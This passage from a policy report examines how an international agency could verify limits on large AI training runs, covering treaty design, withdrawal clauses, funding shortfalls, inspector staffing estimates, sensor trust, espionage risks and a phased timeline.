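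Other proposals would start with the existing network of government AI safety institutes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold must pass audits of their models, security and management. The network, rather than a new inspectorate, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. It has no such power now. Belfield proposes that the network first test models. Agreement on common safeguards and monitoring of them would follow, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

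Mark Robinson, a science diplomat at Oxford, proposes an International AI Agency with UN backing. He negotiated 74 arrangements for the ITER fusion project, whose members include rivals such as the United States, China and Russia, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (*Mark Robinson*). Robinson would begin with an agreement between the United States and China, possibly by 2028, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Once that had built some trust, other states would join an agency with a director general and a board of governors, as at the IAEA. A working inspectorate would therefore come later than the bilateral agreement.

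MIRI proposes a similar path with a more ambitious goal. The United States and China would first share information and warn each other about large training runs, then test verification methods together, and only then adopt binding limits. Their existing incident channel would fit the early stages, though it doesn't yet cover training runs.

These proposals also suggest how the three legal routes could work together. The two powers could negotiate the limits, a treaty could give an agency inspection rights, and the General Assembly could invite every state to join. The Security Council could still act against smaller states that broke the rules.

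### Military data centres

An agreement that exempted military sites would be easy to evade, because a government could move a forbidden training run to an army base. But neither the United States nor China would let the other's inspectors walk freely around a military data centre.

Scher and colleagues would require states to declare such sites but would allow lighter inspections, with less physical access for foreign inspectors and more monitoring by automatic sensors. They admit that other members may find this unfair. This approach also depends on sensors that nobody has yet proved reliable at that scale.

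The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection through "managed access". The state may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and let inspectors choose only some of the rooms at random. Most of these measures could work in a data centre, but logging off the computers would defeat the purpose, because inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. A better rule might let the armed forces hide the content of their work but not the number of chips, their power use or the connections between them.

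### Leaving the agreement

Most arms control treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. Other states still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid.

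If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, states generally could not leave it legally, but they might refuse to join or cheat instead. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

Finke recommends four months' notice. He imagines a state outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the data centre was ready. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave the clause out.

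MIRI's draft would require a state to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing, and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack its AI projects after it left. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for these conditions. The United States and China seem very unlikely to agree to give up their data centres as a condition of leaving.

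The two proposals also differ on how long the agreement should last. MIRI's would have no end date, with a review every three years. Finke's would expire after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. None of the eight treaty regimes Finke surveyed specifies how its members would know that the danger had passed. An end date might make it easier for governments to join, but developers who expected the limits to lapse would spend the final year preparing to race.

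### Protection against the agency and its strongest members

Staff at an agency with these powers could leak trade secrets, and its leaders could tighten the rules without good reason. MIRI's draft has some protections against both. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and a state must approve the inspectors for any challenge inspection on its territory. The director general may change a compute threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

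The draft gives other countries much weaker protection against the United States and China. The two governments could amend the treaty by themselves, and the changes would bind every other member. Both governments would also receive all the agency's information unfiltered, including what India or France had declared about its own data centres.

The most dangerous article allows any member to sabotage or bomb an AI project, as a last resort, if it has credible evidence that the project aims at superintelligence. The council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States could block any finding that an American attack was unjustified.

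For smaller states to trust a treaty, it would need to give them a vote on amendments, let a court or tribunal outside the council hear complaints, and limit what information the agency could share with any government. Members could omit the article on attacks, as most arms control treaties do.

The agency would also need staff who did not work for their home governments. Governments lent UNSCOM many of its inspectors and went on paying them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, which made Iraq's complaints about spying look justified. UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, hired its inspectors as UN employees.

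## What staff, money and equipment would the agency need, and how soon could it work?

If an AI agency employed its own inspectors, its members would have to pay for them, and the budgets of the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies give a rough idea of the cost. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. Around 870 people work in its safeguards department, and about 275 of them regularly travel to inspect sites, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards*. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 checks at over 1,380 places.

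The chemical weapons agency, the OPCW, is much smaller. It has €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and plans 210 inspections of chemical plants (OPCW 2025). Together the two agencies spend about €205 million a year on verification. That would buy about 7,500 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

### Members who pay late

Even these modest budgets are in trouble. IAEA members froze the agency's budget for 2026, although its planners expected prices to rise by 3.8 per cent. The G-77 (2026) complained in May that the draft for 2027 repeated the freeze, which amounts to another real-terms cut of 3.8 per cent. The regular budget did not cover almost a quarter of the €224 million that the IAEA wanted for verification in 2026. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes how some governments insist on small budgets, then pay separately for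 the programmes they consider vital.

Many IAEA members also pay late. In May 2026 they still owed the agency €124.2 million, according to the EU, or 28 per cent of what it charges them in a year. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reports that by June more than half had not paid that year's contributions, and the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. The United States and China are responsible for 45 per cent of the budget, and Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) reports that both increasingly pay late.

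The OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget in November, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that its director-general planned to pause operations in December and might have to stop destroying weapons in Syria. Inspectors had waited more than a decade for proper access to Syria's hidden weapons, and OPCW members had chosen to fund the work there mainly through voluntary contributions. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has since halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

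The UN could not easily fund an AI inspectorate itself. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion (UN News, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025), and IISD reports that budget cuts abolished 2,900 posts. Members owed the UN almost $1.6 billion in December 2025. In June 2026 the General Assembly scrapped a rule that had made the UN return "unspent" money it had never received (UN News, *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received*, 2026). Even so, officials warned that the UN could run out of cash by the end of August (Louis, *UN risks going broke by August end*, 2026).

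An AI agency would be even more exposed to late payment, because the United States and China would probably be both its largest funders and the countries it inspected most. Either could weaken inspections by paying late, even if it let every inspector in. The OPCW aims to keep a reserve of €8 million to €9 million, enough for about five weeks of operations. An AI agency would be safer with a reserve that covered a full year.

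Donations from companies would create a different problem, because the agency would be taking money from firms it inspects. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that the office supporting the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue will apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology firms. This conflict of interest would be much more serious for an inspection agency than for a body that writes reports.

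### An estimate for 500 data centres

No state has published a staffing plan for an AI inspectorate, so the following estimate is only an illustration. Suppose states declare 500 data centres, and three inspectors visit each one four times a year for five days. The visits would take

500 sites × 4 visits × 3 inspectors × 5 days = 30,000 inspector-days a year.

If each inspector spent 150 days a year in the field, the agency would need 200 inspectors.

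The assumption of 150 days is optimistic. According to Nuclear Engineering International, IAEA inspectors spent just over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. If the 275 regular inspectors did all of that work, they averaged 51 days each. At that rate, the AI agency would need about 590 inspectors. Its inspectors might average more days in the field than the IAEA's, because most large data centres are in a few countries and inspectors could live near them.

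Quarterly visits would still leave each site without inspectors for 345 days a year. A data centre with a million H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days, between two visits. The agency could close that gap by keeping two inspectors at every site day and night. A week has 168 hours, so it takes at least four people to fill one post continuously, and about five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. The agency would then need

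500 sites × 2 posts × 5 people = 5,000 inspectors.

The table's cost estimate uses the IAEA's verification budget, which comes to about €620,000 per regular inspector, including analysts, laboratories, equipment and travel.

| Arrangement | Inspectors | Rough cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly visits, 150 field days each | 200 | €125 million |
| Quarterly visits, 51 field days each | 590 | €370 million |
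| Two inspectors always at every site | 5,000 | €3.1 billion |

Keeping inspectors on site at all times could cost about as much as the UN's regular budget, though the figure would probably be lower because resident inspectors travel less and need fewer laboratories. Their pay alone would still exceed $500 million a year at OPCW rates.

Remote sensors could provide continuous coverage with far fewer people. Keeping ten analysts on duty at all times, each watching 50 sites, would require a staff of 50. The agency would also need people to investigate alarms. If every site produced one unexplained alarm a month, and two inspectors spent two days on each, the agency would need another 160 inspectors, each working 150 days a year in the field. With one alarm a week, it would need almost 700. Reducing false alarms could therefore save more money than any other improvement.

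Members could pay for the inspections through a charge on chips. If manufacturers sold 10 million H100-equivalents a year, a charge of about $40 on each would cover the middle estimate of €370 million (about $405 million). That is roughly 0.13 per cent of a $30,000 price. Sales are probably higher, since Broadcom alone shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires states to reimburse the OPCW for checking the destruction of their chemical weapons. Some are behind on those payments too, so chip makers should pay the charge before delivery.

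### Hiring people whom AI companies want

*Inspector (P-3)*, an OPCW vacancy notice that closed in February 2026, lists a salary of about $105,000 a year, on which most staff pay no income tax. Anthropic advertised research engineering jobs in 2025 at more than $300,000 a year, plus shares. Sam Altman said the same year that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. One bonus of that size would cover the salaries of more than 900 OPCW inspectors for a year.

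Most AI inspectors would not need to be leading researchers, since data centre technicians could count chips, check seals and read meters. Some staff would have to understand training code well enough to spot a forged record of a training run. Fifty such specialists on $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which an agency with a budget of $405 million could afford. The UN pay scale is a bigger obstacle, because it has no salaries that high. States could exempt the agency from it, as they have exempted the World Bank. Some specialists would also accept less for work they believed in, and Britain's AI institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on government pay.

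Keeping staff independent could be harder than paying them. The OPCW calls itself a "non-career organisation" and normally limits its professional staff to seven years. In AI, regular turnover would help keep the agency's knowledge current. But an inspector who expected to need a new job might avoid offending a company that could offer one, or might bring it a rival's secrets. The agency could bar inspectors from joining such companies for a year or two after leaving, but it would then have to pay them more.

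The agency would also need a team ready for challenge inspections. The OPCW (2025) trains inspectors for them and certifies their skills. Under the 24-hour deadline in MIRI's draft treaty, an AI agency would have to choose and train its team before receiving a request.

### Equipment that two rivals would trust

Inspectors would need a trusted computing cluster to repeat parts of a training run, and Baker and colleagues list such clusters among the things that still need to be built. In the earlier example, a cluster of 1,000 H100s took about 100 hours to check one data centre with 100,000. Checking 20 data centres of that size four times a year would take 8,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one cluster could just about manage it. Its chips would cost around $30 million.

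Developers might refuse to send their models to a shared building. Putting a separate cluster at each of the 20 sites would avoid that, but would raise the cost of the chips to $600 million and leave them idle most of the time. The agency would also need several kinds of chip, because some developers use Google's instead of Nvidia's and different chips give slightly different results. It would have to buy new chips whenever developers upgraded.

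Sensors would be cheaper, but the United States and China would have to supervise their manufacture together and check a random sample for hidden spying equipment. If someone had rigged 100 of 10,000 sensors, examining 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten were rigged, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. The two sides should therefore also assign the sensors to sites at random, so that a saboteur could not direct the rigged ones to the most valuable sites.

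Some existing equipment could help in early trials. Ansari notes that H100 chips already have counters that record operations, data traffic and power use. Adapting these would be the cheapest way to measure computing on the chip itself, but Ansari considers this the weakest method against someone determined to cheat, because engineers designed the counters to find faults, and software can access them.

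### Making the agency a poor target for spies

Intelligence services target international inspectorates. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers outside the OPCW's headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, the Bush administration also wiretapped Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, because it found him too lenient towards Iran.

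OPCW members set up a special security fund in November 2018. Demonstrators forced their way into the headquarters three years later, and the OPCW was still paying for better physical security in 2025. For 2026, members put €1.75 million into the fund from a surplus made up mostly of late contributions. An AI agency could not rely on such surpluses to pay for its security. If it kept the weights of several companies' models in one place, one break-in could give a thief more than breaking into any one of those companies.

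The agency's best protection against data theft would be to collect very little, for example hashes of developers' files instead of the files themselves. It would still hold a list of every large declared data centre and details of how its sensors worked. A hostile state could use the list to choose targets, and anyone breaking the rules could use the sensor details to evade detection. Outside experts should therefore try to break into the agency's computers before any developer has to send it information.

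### From incident reports to continuous monitoring

The agency could begin with tasks that need little access and add more intrusive ones as staff and equipment became ready. The dates below are rough guesses based on preparation starting in January 2027 and the United States and China signing a treaty by the end of 2028, which would be fast by historical standards.

| Step | What it needs | Possible date |
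|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and a public database | A common form and a few dozen staff | 2027 |
| Voluntary trials at a few data centres | Willing companies and test equipment | 2027–28 |
| Declarations and a first count of chips | A treaty, and national laws that apply it | 2029 |
| Routine inspections | Several hundred trained inspectors | 2029–30 |
| Continuous monitoring with separate sensors | Devices that both sides have tested | 2030–32 |
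| Chips that record their own work | New chips in most data centres | 2032–34 |

Earlier agencies took very different amounts of time to begin inspections. The IAEA opened in 1957 and carried out its first inspection five years later. The OPCW sent out its first inspectors in June 1997, just over a month after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, because a preparatory commission had spent four years writing procedures and training people.

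UNMOVIC, the commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons, began inspections even more quickly, 19 days after the Security Council adopted its final demand for access in November 2002. The Council had created the commission in December 1999, when Iraq was refusing to admit inspectors, and the commission recruited and trained staff while it waited.

AI would change a great deal even if the agency were set up quickly. The lowest estimate that Barnett cites is that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start of 2027 would take less than 4 × 10²⁵ by 2030. If the power capacity of the largest data centre kept doubling every ten months, it would grow twelvefold in those three years. An agency that designed its inspections around the sites and compute thresholds of 2027 would be out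 of date when it opened, so its staff would need authority to revise their methods without a new treaty.

If the worst dangers arrive before 2030, the agency would have to manage without most of its planned sensors, but it could concentrate its inspectors at the sites with the most chips. Keeping two people day and night at the 20 largest data centres would take 200 inspectors, the same number as in the optimistic estimate for visiting all 500 quarterly. The same cover would take 860 inspectors at the 86 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which have an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Resident inspectors could not tell exactly what the chips were computing, but they could notice new equipment, talk to staff and order a closer check within hours.

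### What could start before a treaty

Some of this work needs no government's permission. Researchers could build the public database that Krawec proposes, and the IAEA's experience suggests it would need few people. In the IAEA's nuclear version, software collects and labels the material, and each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries for particular countries. Developers could also voluntarily report incidents, outside audits and their use of compute. Cloud companies already record for billing which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. They could agree on a common format for these records now and disclose them later if the law required it.

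Baker and colleagues want governments and philanthropists to fund the missing research, companies to host trials, and experts to attack the resulting devices. Governments could also rehearse inspections. In 2008 and 2009, British and Norwegian officials practised checking the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. They swapped roles, with Norway playing the country that owned the weapon and Britain playing a country without nuclear weapons. American and Chinese engineers could swap roles in the same way at a small data centre with no real secrets.

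The IAEA's verification budget is about €200,000 per safeguards employee, so a preparatory team of 50 would cost around €10 million a year. A few countries such as Britain, Japan and Germany could pay for that without waiting for the United States or China. The team could write procedures, train inspectors and test sensors in those countries' data centres. But it should invite American and Chinese engineers from the start, because neither government would accept equipment that its own experts had not examined. Repeating the tests later could use up the time saved by starting early.
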